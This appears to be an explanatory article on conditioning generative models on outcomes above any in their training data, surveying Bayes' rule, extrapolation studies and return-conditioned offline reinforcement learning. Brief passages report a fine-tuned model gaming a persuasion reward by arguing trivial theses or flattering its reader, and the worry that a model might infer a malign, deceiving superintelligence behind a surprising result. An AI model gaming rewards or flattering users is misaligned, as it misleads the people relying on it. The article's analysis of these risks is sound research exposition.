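# Conditioning generative models on outcomes better than any in their training data

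## What it means to condition a model on an outcome

A generative model is a program that learns the distribution of some kind of data, such as English text, photographs or protein sequences, and produces new samples from it. Large language models, for example, are trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one), and they generate whole texts by repeating this prediction. Without further instruction, a generative model produces samples typical of its training data. Users mostly want something more particular, so they condition the model by restricting its distribution to cases where a stated fact is true, for instance that the text is in French or that White won the chess game.

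One can also condition a model on the result being good. A chemist can ask for a molecule that binds strongly, a game researcher for a run with a high score, and a reader for an essay by a brilliant author. Some AI safety researchers have proposed asking for research papers from a future in which people have solved AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Requests like these may require something better than anything in the model's training data, and it isn't obvious what the model will produce in response.

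Users can impose a condition in a few ways. A prompt supplies the opening of a text, and the model continues it. A control token is a label on each training example, such as a score, which the user later sets to the value they want. Fine-tuning trains the model further until its outputs mostly meet the condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use such models safely, counts both prompting and fine-tuning as conditioning, though how well that description fits fine-tuned models is disputed. It also suggests tagging training texts with dates and web addresses, so that a user could ask for a text from a particular site on a particular day.

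### Bayes' rule, with novices and experts

Bayes' rule gives conditioning its exact meaning. Write x for a possible output and y for the outcome:

p(x given y) = p(x) × p(y given x) / p(y)

The first factor, p(x), is how common outputs like x are in the model's distribution. The second, p(y given x), is how likely x is to lead to the outcome. The divisor p(y) is the same for every x and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so people often leave it out and write that p(x given y) is proportional to p(x) times p(y given x). An essay that hardly anybody would write gets little weight, even if it would certainly earn a top score, as long as more common essays also have some chance of a top score.

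Suppose the training data consist of scored essays by 1,000 authors, of whom 900 are novices and 100 are experts. If 1% of the novices and 30% of the experts score 9 or more, the high scorers are 9 novices and 30 experts, so 77% of them are experts. A model conditioned on "9 or more" should therefore write like an expert about three-quarters of the time and like a high-scoring novice the rest of the time.

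The mix of authors matters as much as the scores do. If experts were 1% of the authors, the same request would produce expert writing only 23% of the time. In both cases, conditioning shifts probability towards the better authors already in the mix, without creating a new kind of author.

### Conditioning and maximizing

A maximizer searches for the output with the highest score, regardless of p(x). *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Jozdien, illustrates how conditioning differs. In its example, a generative model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone going to a store to buy them. It doesn't describe a paperclip maximizer, the AI often used in safety writing that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Both would satisfy the request, but shopping trips are far more common in the world that the training data describe.

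*When can a mimic surprise you?* (Johnston, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which conditioning and fine-tuning produce very different books from the same data. Few books persuade a randomly chosen reader of their thesis, but those that do cover many topics, so conditioning on persuasion should also produce books on many topics. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model with a reward that depends on whether a real reader ends up agreeing, and the penalty for failure is severe, every book the model produces argues that the sky is blue. A reader is sure to agree with that thesis, and the penalty eliminates books whose success depends on chance.

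Conditioning a model on an outcome y can make no output more than 1/p(y) times as probable as it was before. This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each output x by p(y given x)/p(y), and p(y given x) can't exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. According to a summary of her result by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked), the expected harm from drawing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from the top 1% at most 100 times.

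In the essay example, 3.9% of all authors score 9 or more, so conditioning on such a score can make any particular bad essay at most about 26 times more likely. For a one-in-a-billion outcome, the factor could be as high as a billion. The paperclip example is reassuring because buying paperclips is an ordinary thing to do. But if the outcome requires more paperclips than any store could supply, a shopping trip can no longer produce it. Conditioning then gives all the probability to whatever still can, however rare it was to begin with.

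### A score that nobody earned

If the essay model is asked for a score of 12 when the highest score in the data is 11, counting no longer helps. No authors scored 12, so the share of experts among those who did is 0/0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, which applies only when the condition has a probability above zero. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that this definition gives no value when the condition has probability zero, even where a conditional probability makes good sense.

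A score that is missing from the data can also have a probability above zero. Someone could fit a smooth curve to the scores, read off a small probability for 12, and apply Bayes' rule as before. But the answer then depends on the choice of curve. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves, and the novices' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the experts' standard deviation is 1.5 points, 91% of the authors who score 12 or above are experts. If it is 1 point, only 27% are. Both versions match the 1% and the 30% exactly. A complete list of scores would help to choose between them, but a list that stops at 11 can't show whether the curve keeps its shape above that.

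King and Zeng describe the same difficulty in political science. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), they fit a straight line and a quadratic curve to simulated data with x values from 1 to 2. The two fits are almost indistinguishable within that range but diverge enormously outside it. The usual confidence intervals don't reflect this divergence, because each is calculated on the assumption that its own model is correct. They also give the example of a regression in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, which implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), they prove that inferences depend more on the choice of model the farther they lie from the data.

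A trained network is also a fitted curve, with many more parameters, so its output for a 12 depends on how it generalizes as well as on the data. Experiments have given different results. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs grew less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. They argue that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants. An essay model that behaved this way would ignore the 12 and write like a random author from the data, usually a novice. But it might not, because Kang and colleagues worked with high-dimensional inputs, whereas a score is a single number, and they found exceptions such as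 adversarial inputs.

*Time Series Simulation by Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (2019) trained a model on synthetic points whose average position moved along a circle while their spread changed smoothly. Given conditions beyond both ends of the training range, the model continued the pattern correctly. This is good evidence that conditional models can extrapolate when a simple regularity continues past the data. It is much less clear whether essay quality follows any such regularity.

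Users may not be able to tell from the output which of these has happened. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, describe "silent extrapolation" in flow-matching models, which generate data by moving random noise along learned paths. Given a condition unlike any in training, these models still return a plausible sample. They attribute this to smoothness. Training favors networks whose behavior changes little when the condition changes a little, so the network treats an invalid condition much like the valid ones close to it. They also cite a version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, that was trained without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It could not forecast a Category 5 storm and predicted mild conditions instead.

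### What "better than the data" can mean

The simplest case is a request for a score outside the range in the training data, such as the score of 12. A developer can at least detect this by comparing the requested score with the largest one in the data.

A request is harder to recognize as outside the training data when it describes a superhuman author, meaning a writer or player more able than any whose work is in the data. "An essay by someone far more gifted than any essayist in history" contains only familiar words, but no writing in the data fits the whole description. Some evidence from other kinds of model suggests that unfamiliar combinations cause trouble even when their parts are familiar. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue that plain diffusion models (the type behind many image generators) often can't produce samples for a combination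 of conditions that lies outside what they learned for each condition separately. They conjecture that in some settings no technique applied at generation time can efficiently fix this.

A commenter on Jozdien's essay raised a related doubt, that "superhuman alignment researcher" is a very new context for a language model. If the model generalizes badly there, it may be a mistake to picture a simulated person behind the text at all. Jozdien replied that a strong enough model would have the parts needed to simulate at least a good researcher, so the remaining problem would be finding the right prompt. This reply is less convincing for a superhuman researcher.

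A model can also be conditioned on an event that has never happened. Jozdien's example is a prompt for the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. No such broadcast exists, but a capable model could infer a good deal about it from data on broadcasts and emergencies. Although the event never occurs in the training data, the model assigns it a small but nonzero probability, so the conditional probability has a definite value and Bayes' rule applies without any special assumption. The quality of the answer depends on how well the model represents the world.

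These meanings are easy to confuse, but one can apply without the others. A typing error can put a 12 in the record even if the author was not exceptional. On a scale that stops at 10, an author more able than anyone in the data would score a 10, as many others do. A cure for a disease might be unprecedented and still be the work of researchers no more able than today's.

### The cause behind the outcome

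Stating an outcome leaves open how it came about, and the model has to fill that in. Write z for the hidden cause. Summing over the possible causes gives:

p(x given y) = Σ p(z given y) × p(x given z and y)

The model in effect infers the probable causes of the outcome and then produces output that fits them. Hubinger and colleagues call the first step back inference. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably already there today. Another of their examples is a report that Hubinger, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, has left the area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. With much more information, that explanation is ruled out and few ordinary ones remain, so the model might infer something stranger, such as an earthquake.

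A high score may come from skill, luck, a faulty record or a different author from the one the user had in mind, and each cause implies a different essay. If the cause is skill, the essay is good. If it is luck, the essay may be ordinary, and if somebody mistyped the score, the essay could be anything. Johnston gives the example of a reader who wants books she will enjoy. The books she enjoyed in the past were mostly fantasy novels, but a model pushed to please her could produce books that flatter her.

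The user can add further conditions to rule out the unwanted causes, but these can only concern what a record shows, not what is true in the world. Hubinger and colleagues call them observation conditionals. A user can ask for an essay whose record shows a 12. Asking for one that deserves a 12 only adds words to the prompt, and people also write those words about essays that don't deserve it. The less likely the outcome, the more room this limit leaves for odd causes. A complete solution to the alignment problem, dated today, would be so surprising that a model might attribute it to a malign superintelligence that had deceived everyone involved.

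## Policies conditioned on a return above any in the data

Video games and robot simulations compute scores automatically, whereas scoring an essay takes judgment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards, can therefore test directly whether a model can outperform its training data. They record many runs of a task, train a generative model on the recordings, condition it on a higher return (total reward) than any run reached, and measure the return it achieves.

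These experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions itself. The behavior policy is whatever chose the recorded actions. It may be a person, a half-trained program or one that acts at random.

### From recordings to a policy

Developers first label every recorded action with its return-to-go, the total points the run earned from that step to the end. If a run earned 0, 3 and 2 points at successive steps, the labels are 5, 5 and 2. Developers then train a network to predict each recorded action from the situation and the label. They use maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of −log π(a given s, g) over all recorded steps, where π is the network's policy, s the situation, a the action and g the label. Steps labeled 5 and steps labeled 2 count equally in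 this sum, so training does not favor actions that were followed by higher returns.

At run time, the user enters a target return in place of the training label. The network chooses an action, the environment gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. If the target was 5 and the agent has earned 3 points, the network chooses its next action using a target of 2.

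Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning. It takes the reward as an input and outputs the action, whereas many other methods predict rewards from actions. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its model takes the recent past as one sequence (return-to-go, situation, action, return-to-go and so on, over the last 30 steps in most of the paper's Atari games) and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. RvS, which Emmons and colleagues published the same year, gives a plain network only the current situation and the target.

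Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analyzed this family of methods mathematically in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Much of what follows relies on their analysis.

### The reweighting formula

With unlimited data and a perfect network, training recovers the conditional distribution of actions in the recordings. Bayes' rule gives its form:

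P(a given s, g) = β(a given s) × P(g given s, a) / P(g given s)

Here β(a given s) is how often the behavior policy took action a in situation s. The fraction compares how often the return g followed that action in s with how often g followed s overall. Conditioning on g thus reweights the behavior policy toward actions that g followed more often than usual.

Suppose the behavior policy turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and a return of 10 followed 5% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns. Then 4% of all runs turned left and earned 10, and 8% turned right and earned 10, so a policy with a target of 10 turns right two-thirds of the time. If no run ever earned 12, a target of 12 gives 0/0, as it did for the essays. If the behavior policy never went straight, β is zero for that action, so going straight has a probability of zero at every target where the formula is defined.

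The formula applies to one step, but in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, it can be multiplied along a whole run. After action a has earned a reward r and led to the next situation, the chance of earning g in total equals the chance of earning g − r from there. The numerator at each step therefore cancels the denominator at the next. What remains is

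P(run given target) = β(run) × [1 if the run's return equals the target, otherwise 0] / P(target)

An ideal return-conditioned policy in such an environment acts as the behavior policy does when it earns the target return. It can do far better than the behavior policy's average, but no better than the behavior policy's best.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In their Key-to-Door task, the agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third, and it gets a reward only at the end. An agent that moves at random succeeds 3.1% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time when trained on 1,000 random runs, which should contain about 31 successes, and 94.6% of the time when trained on 10,000. A much cruder method, training a network to copy only the successful runs, did about as well, succeeding 69.9% and 95.1% of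 the time.

Their results on simulated walking robots show that the return label is useful only when the recordings vary in ability, as with the novice and expert essayists, because conditioning then has something to select from. They took the recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which an expert scores 100. In its "medium" datasets, one mediocre policy made all the recordings, and conditioning on a high return gained little over copying everything. The Decision Transformer scored 42.6 against 43.1 for copying on the robot HalfCheetah, 67.6 against 63.9 on Hopper and 74.0 against 77.3 on Walker. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the practice runs of a program on its way to that mediocre level, so they mix bad play with better play. On these, the Decision Transformer scored 36.6 against 4.3, 82.7 against 27.6 and 66.6 against 36.9 for the same three robots.

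### Raising the target

The formula describes what a perfect network does for returns that occur in the data. A real network also produces an action for returns that don't occur there, and that action might be good. Chen and colleagues tested this by sweeping the target over a wide range and recording the average return at each setting. The target and the average return were highly correlated on every task, and almost equal on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could also set targets above the highest return in the dataset, and they concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation."

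This is evidence of extrapolation, but from a low starting point. The Atari dataset was a 1% sample of the games another program played while learning, so the best game in it may fall well short of that program's best. In the main comparison, the Decision Transformer scored 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. Doing somewhat better than weak play probably takes more of the same behavior, such as surviving longer, rather than a new strategy, so a smooth curve through the recorded returns could plausibly continue that far.

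The subtraction step also makes an excessive target harder to meet as the run goes on. Suppose the best recorded run earned 10 points and the user asks for 12. If the agent matches that run throughout, the target stays 2 points too high. At the start, the target is only 20% above what the best run earned. Near the end, when the best run had 1 point left to earn, the network receives a target of 3, three times the highest value in the training data for that situation.

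Researchers often treat the target return as a setting to tune. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried RvS at 80%, 100% and 120% of the maximum return and reported whichever did best on each task. Even so, value-based methods, which estimate the return each action will lead to, beat RvS on most of the benchmark datasets they selected. The gap was widest in the mazes, where the recorded behavior was very random and good routes had to combine pieces of different runs.

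### What the theorem guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives three assumptions under which a return-conditioned policy achieves the return the user asked for. The task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the target that the network receives in situation s.

1. Return coverage: from every starting situation, the behavior policy earns exactly the target with probability at least α.
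2. Near determinism: at every step, the chance that the reward or the next situation departs from a fixed rule is at most ε.
3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) equals the reward plus f of the next situation.

Then, for an ideal network with unlimited data,

average target − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic task ε is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for any positive α. The policy then earns at least the target on average, so a user who enters the best possible return gets optimal play. Random environments require the extra term because luck can also produce a high return.

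The bound weakens quickly as coverage falls. The shortfall can't exceed H, the largest possible return, so the bound is informative only if ε × (1/α + 2) × H is below 1. For a task of 100 steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each, this requires α above 12.5%, meaning that more than one in eight recorded runs must already earn exactly the target.

When the target is above every return that the behavior policy can earn, α is zero and 1/α is infinite. The bound doesn't apply even in a fully deterministic environment, because zero times infinity has no definite value and the proof divides by the probability of the target. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the policy will succeed, which depends on how the network generalizes.

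Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second theorem explains why training gives so little control over this. With finite data, the trained policy can fall short of the ideal one by up to

(C/α) × H² × √(2L)

where L is the average training error and C limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any situation than the behavior policy did. This theorem needs coverage in every situation, not only at the start. The 1/α appears because training counts each return as often as it occurs. A return that follows one run in a thousand makes up about a thousandth of the training error, so the network can be badly wrong about it at little cost. A return that never occurs makes up none of it. The network's behavior at that target is then a by-product of fitting the other returns.

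### When the best return is possible but very rare

A target can also have positive coverage and still require too much data to reach in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where a return-conditioned policy needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs to improve on the behavior policy.

The agent first chooses between two rooms, each with two actions. In the good room, one action earns 1 point each time, and in the poor room, one action earns half a point. The behavior policy chooses each room half the time. It takes the rewarded action with probability 0.1 in the good room and 0.5 in the poor room. Earning k points requires k rewarded actions in the good room, which have probability 0.1^k, and 2k in the poor room, which have probability 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k.

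With these numbers, most high targets are counterproductive. For a target of 3, the two probabilities are 0.001 and about 0.016, so the reweighted policy enters the good room only 6% of the time. In a task of 20 steps with a target of 9, it enters the good room about once in 3,800 tries. Only a target above 10 reverses this, because no run can earn that much in the poor room and the policy therefore always enters the good one. But fewer than one in ten billion recorded runs earns such a return, and fewer than one in 10^20 does at 40 steps.

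The example also shows a risk of extrapolation. Across the range of returns in a realistic dataset, the higher the return, the more likely it is that the agent entered the poor room. A network that extended this trend to returns above the data would choose the wrong room with even higher probability.

Dynamic programming, the basis of value-based methods, avoids the problem by working with single steps. It estimates the value of a situation as the reward for one step plus the value of the next situation, and repeats this until the estimates are consistent. To find the good room, it needs data on each kind of step, but not on ten rewarded actions in a row. The behavior policy takes the rewarded action in that room one time in ten, so the data includes that step.

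A simple experiment by the same authors shows that the difficulty also arises outside constructed examples. They recorded random walks of a point in a plane, drifting towards the top right, and put a goal region in the middle. They then scored the walks under three reward schemes. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, RvS and the Decision Transformer did well, though not as well as the value-based method IQL (implicit Q-learning). Both had trouble when only the goal gave a reward. In the third scheme, a ring of negative rewards surrounded the goal, so almost any random walk that reached it lost more points than it gained. Neither return-conditioned method learned to achieve a positive return there, although the point moved by the same rules and the route to the goal was the same in all three schemes.

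### Joining good parts of different runs

The recordings often contain all the parts of an excellent run, but spread across different runs. One run may begin well and end badly, while another does the opposite. Trajectory stitching joins the good parts. It is the least demanding way to beat the best run in the data, since it uses only actions that the behavior policy took in the same situation.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example in which the Decision Transformer can't reliably achieve a return above any in its training data. At each step, action a1 has a reward of 0 and action a2 has a reward of 1, so the best run takes a2 twice, for a return of 2. The dataset contains two runs, a1 followed by a2 and a2 followed by a1, each with a return of 1. Together, the two runs include both actions at each step.

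Both runs carry the label 1 at the first step, but they take different actions there. Maximum likelihood minimizes −log π(a1) − log π(a2), so it gives each action probability 1/2. Suppose the user then enters a target of 2. No recorded run began with that label, so the model's choice depends on how it generalizes. Zhou and colleagues assume that in an unfamiliar case the model mixes its responses to recorded cases that end in the same situation. The only such case is the first step with label 1, so the model again chooses a1 half the time. After a1 the agent can earn at most 1 point in total, so even if it plays perfectly after a2, its average return is at most 1.5.

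Dynamic programming solves this by working backward. At the second step, a2 gives a reward of 1, so the second situation has a value of 1. At the first step, a2 also gives a reward of 1 and leads to that situation, for a total of 2.

The assumption about generalization may not hold, because a real network could respond to the target of 2 by favoring a2. Zhou and colleagues have another result that doesn't need this assumption. It applies to policies that, like RvS, see only the current situation and the remaining target. Its simplest case compares two tasks, each with two steps and two buttons, L and R. In the first task, pressing R earns 1 point at the first step and pressing L earns 1 point at the second. In the other task, pressing L earns 1 point at both steps. The best possible return is 2 in both tasks.

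For the first task, suppose the recorded runs are LL and RR. For the other, they are LR and RL. All four runs earn 1 point. When the developer labels the actions with their returns-to-go, both datasets turn into the same training examples:

- first step: L with 1 point to go, and R with 1 point to go
- second step: L with 1 point to go, and R with 0 points to go

A target of 2 requires R first in one task and L first in the other. Since the training examples are identical, any method of this kind produces the same policy for both tasks, and in at least one of them that policy loses at least half a point on average. Better extrapolation can't fix this, because the labeling discards which action earned the point.

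Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested what networks do in such cases with a task in which a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. In their easier dataset, some runs went from the starting area towards the top, and others went from the left side to the goal. An agent could succeed by following the first kind of run until it crossed the path of the second, then following the second to the goal. RvS, with a target that no run from the starting area had earned, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It reads the recent history, and every recorded history that began in the starting area continued to the top.

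In the harder dataset, Brandfonbrener and colleagues added runs that went from the starting area to the right, away from the goal. RvS then did no better than copying the highest-scoring runs. The extra runs should have made little difference if the high target had been steering RvS towards the goal. They conclude that the target hadn't caused the earlier success, and that the policy "simply defaults to the behavior." This resembles the drift towards a default guess that Kang and colleagues saw in image and text models. Together with the Seaquest result, the finding suggests that a network's response to an impossible target varies from task to task, so success in one game is weak evidence that the method will work in another.

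### Adding the missing runs to the data

One remedy is to generate better runs and train on them. Zhou and colleagues train two additional models on the recordings, one that predicts what each action leads to and one that imitates the behavior policy. They use the first model to simulate the results of the second model's actions, and keep only the simulated runs whose predicted return exceeds the best in the data. Finally, they train a return-conditioned policy on these runs.

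The imitator's input includes no target return and no record of which run it is in. Where two recorded runs pass through the same state, it sometimes starts with one and continues with the other. This stitching happens by chance, and the filter on predicted returns selects the cases where it increased the return.

One test of the new method used a maze. Half the recorded runs reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half followed the direct route but stopped midway. The average recorded return was 40.7 and the best was 71.8. The Decision Transformer scored 57.2, and copying the top 10% of runs scored 54.0. The new method averaged 91.5, well above the best recorded return. In a related test, ordinary return-conditioned networks trained on recordings that included the direct route scored between 89.6 and 113, depending on their size. The new method's imagined runs were thus about as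 useful as real recordings of the direct route were for the smaller networks.

The method also worked on three simulated robot-arm tasks where each recording showed only one half of the job. On the task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, it succeeded 48% of the time, against 7% for plain imitation and 0% for the Decision Transformer. The margins were smaller on the other two tasks (51% against 38%, and 68% against 61%). These results depend on good auxiliary models. On the pick-and-place task, replacing either the environment model or the imitator with a simpler network reduced success to zero.

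In this approach, the gain over the original data comes from the imagined runs. The final policy trains on data that includes these runs, so its target return is within the range of its training data. Conditioning then only has to pick out the best behavior available, which it does well.

### Choosing a target the data can support

Another remedy is to have the model generate the target return. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest path on a graph, where the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. They trained a transformer on random walks and had it generate both the return and the action, favoring the largest return possible from each node. The resulting paths were optimal, although the training data included no expert demonstrations.

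At each node, the model in effect selected the best result that had followed from there, without a user entering a target, and then produced the action that went with it. Because it did this at every step, it could follow one walk up to a junction and a different walk afterwards. A user who sets one number at the start and subtracts rewards from it can't do this, because the number may not match any run that passed through the junction.

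Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, discuss several later methods that work in a similar way. One of them, Reinformer, trains a network to predict a high but attainable return for the current situation, using a form of regression that gives more weight to the higher recorded outcomes. Lin and colleagues argue that a good target should be large and should also appear in the data, which a fixed number entered at the start can't ensure. These methods therefore keep the target for each situation within the data. The whole run can still exceed every recorded one, because it can combine parts of different recorded runs.

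### Adding an estimate of value

Stitching can't produce an action that the behavior policy never took. Lin and colleagues isolate this limit in a task with a single situation. The agent picks a number a and receives the reward 1 − a², so the best choice is 0. They removed every example with a between −0.5 and 0.5 from the data, which left no reward above 0.75. The Decision Transformer was mostly unable to find the better actions, and predicting the target didn't fix this.

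What did solve it was a critic, a separate network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. Their method, called action gradient, leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts its output at run time. Starting from the action that the policy proposes, it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the estimated value rises:

new a = old a + η × (slope of Q at the old a)

The number η sets the size of the step. After a fixed number of steps, the program takes the action with the highest estimated value among those along the way. In the one-situation task, this produced actions near zero that appeared nowhere in the data. A related method, which adds the critic's estimates to the training objective, also produced actions absent from the data.

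This test is easier for the critic than one where the best action lies outside the range of recorded actions. Here the best action's reward is higher than any in the data, but the action lies in a gap with data on both sides, so the critic only has to interpolate smoothly across it.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark results can be used to separate the two kinds of gain. The table averages their scores over six D4RL datasets (medium and medium-replay recordings for the three walking robots).

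| | Fixed target (Decision Transformer) | Predicted target (Reinformer) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| With action gradient | 64.5 | 74.0 |

Moving from a fixed to a predicted target gained about 7 points, mostly from conditioning on better-chosen returns. Adding the critic gained another 5 to 7 points, which came from its estimate of value, not from the target. This split is approximate because Reinformer differs from the Decision Transformer in a few other ways, and Lin and colleagues changed some details of Reinformer before adding the critic. However, on the largest of three navigation mazes, the critic reduced Reinformer's score from 47.4 to 32.2.

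Value estimates have their own weaknesses, which is partly why researchers turned to return conditioning. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a policy that optimizes a learned value function will exploit the function's errors. A return-conditioned policy has no such function to exploit. Lin and colleagues train their critic only on recorded actions, because errors about actions the method had adjusted could feed back into training and grow. They also found that larger values of η lowered scores in most of the environments where they varied it.

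Dynamic programming can fail even when the data include optimal runs. In the version of Zhou and colleagues' maze with recordings of the direct route, the value-based method CQL (conservative Q-learning) scored between 11.5 and 37.8, far below return-conditioned networks of the same size. They attribute this to dynamic programming's requirement that the network be able to represent the result of every update to its own estimates. Making the network larger doesn't guarantee that it can. Return conditioning requires only recordings good enough to learn the best policy from and a network that can represent that policy.

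## High scores caused by luck or measurement error

Most of the experiments so far took place in games and simulators with little randomness. Repeating a sequence of actions that had earned a high return would earn about the same return again, so a high return was strong evidence of good play. In other tasks, returns also depend on chance, and the recorded score is sometimes wrong. Conditioning on a high score selects for everything that raises the recorded score, including luck and measurement error.

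### Preferring a gamble to a sure thing

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct two small tasks in which return conditioning goes wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect network. Each task is a single choice between two actions.

In one task, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The behavior policy chooses each action half the time. Only the gamble produces a return of 1, so by the reweighting formula, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles. Its average return is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the behavior policy. A target of 0.9 would fix this, because only the safe action produces a return of exactly 0.9. But the user would have to know that 0.9 is the best achievable average, even though the highest recorded return is 1.

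In the other task, no target return produces the best policy. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the poor action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and the reward is otherwise 0. The behavior policy chooses the good action only 10% of the time. Runs in which the good action earned 1 make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the data, and so do runs in which the poor action earned 1 (0.9 × 0.1). A policy with a target of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing the good action would earn 0.9 on average. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy with that target chooses the poor action about 99% of the time.

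Conditioning improved on the behavior policy here, which earned 0.18, but it didn't always choose the good action. The poor action was so common that it earned a 1 through luck as often as the good action did ordinarily. This couldn't happen in a deterministic task, where a poor action would never earn a 1 however often the behavior policy took it. A value-based method would avoid the problem in both tasks by averaging all the returns that followed each action, including the zeros.

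The loss can be much larger when the lucky outcome is very good. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 0.01 probability of earning a reward of 100 and the other always earns 10. A policy with a target of 100 chooses the first action, which earns 1 on average.

### Replacing each return with an average

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, work out which targets a return-conditioned policy can reliably reach. They assume unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history of the run. A target that occurs in the data is then reliably achievable if and only if

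P(next situation given history) = P(next situation given history and target)

In other words, knowing that a run met the target must not help predict what the environment did. The gambles fail this test because the gamble succeeded in every recorded run that gambled and earned 1. A policy that copies these runs therefore acts as if gambles always succeed.

Their remedy, called ESPER, changes the labels on the recordings before training the policy:

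1. One network sorts the runs into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes groupings that help a second network predict the environment's next move.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the task where no target could produce a good policy, the runs group naturally by whether they took the good action or the poor one. Their labels become 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy with a target of 0.9 always takes the good action.

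Paster and colleagues tested the method on three tasks involving chance. The first was a gambling task with data from a random policy that chose each of three actions equally often. One action always paid 1. Another paid 1 half the time but averaged a loss of 2.5. With a target of 1, an ideal return-conditioned policy takes this losing gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. The second task was Connect Four against an opponent that failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the recorded games came from a player that always played in that column, presumably a poor strategy that sometimes wins because the opponent fails to block. The third was a simplified version of the game 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

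The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs. CQL is the value-based method that did badly in Zhou and colleagues' maze. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain. Paster and colleagues list it as 0.8 in their table, but they write in the text that it could achieve at most 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. Both figures are below ESPER's.

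In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer performed the same whether it was trained on 5% of the recorded data or all 5 million steps, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested returns with more data. The formula predicts the Decision Transformer's lack of improvement, because adding data doesn't change the proportion of runs that are lucky.

ESPER's drawbacks are mostly in training. It needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues warn that the grouping may fail where no such model can be learned. The two networks in the first step are trained against each other, so the results are sensitive to the training settings, and different training runs can produce different groups. The correction also lowers the highest score a user can request without extrapolating. In the two-action task, the highest label falls from 1 to 0.9 because the labels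 now record how well a kind of behavior does on average. Requesting more than 0.9 is extrapolation again, even if a lucky run scored higher.

### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER still conditions on a single number. Two very different behaviors may have the same average return, and a policy targeting that return would mix them. They also point out that the method accounts for chance in what happens next but not for chance in the rewards.

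Conditioning on a group of runs can also fail when the policy has no memory. Suppose a run consists of two choices between 0 and 1, and one group contains the runs 00 and 11 in equal numbers. A policy given only the current step and the group chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at both steps, so half the time it produces 01 or 10, which belong to a different group. A policy that is also given its first choice avoids this, and Paster and colleagues state their theorem for policies with such memory.

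Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned summary z of the rest of the run. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history and z. Given the history and the action, z must have zero mutual information with each reward and each next situation, meaning that knowing z doesn't help to predict them. The summary can therefore reveal what the agent will do, but not whether it will be lucky. At run time, the program draws many candidate summaries, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

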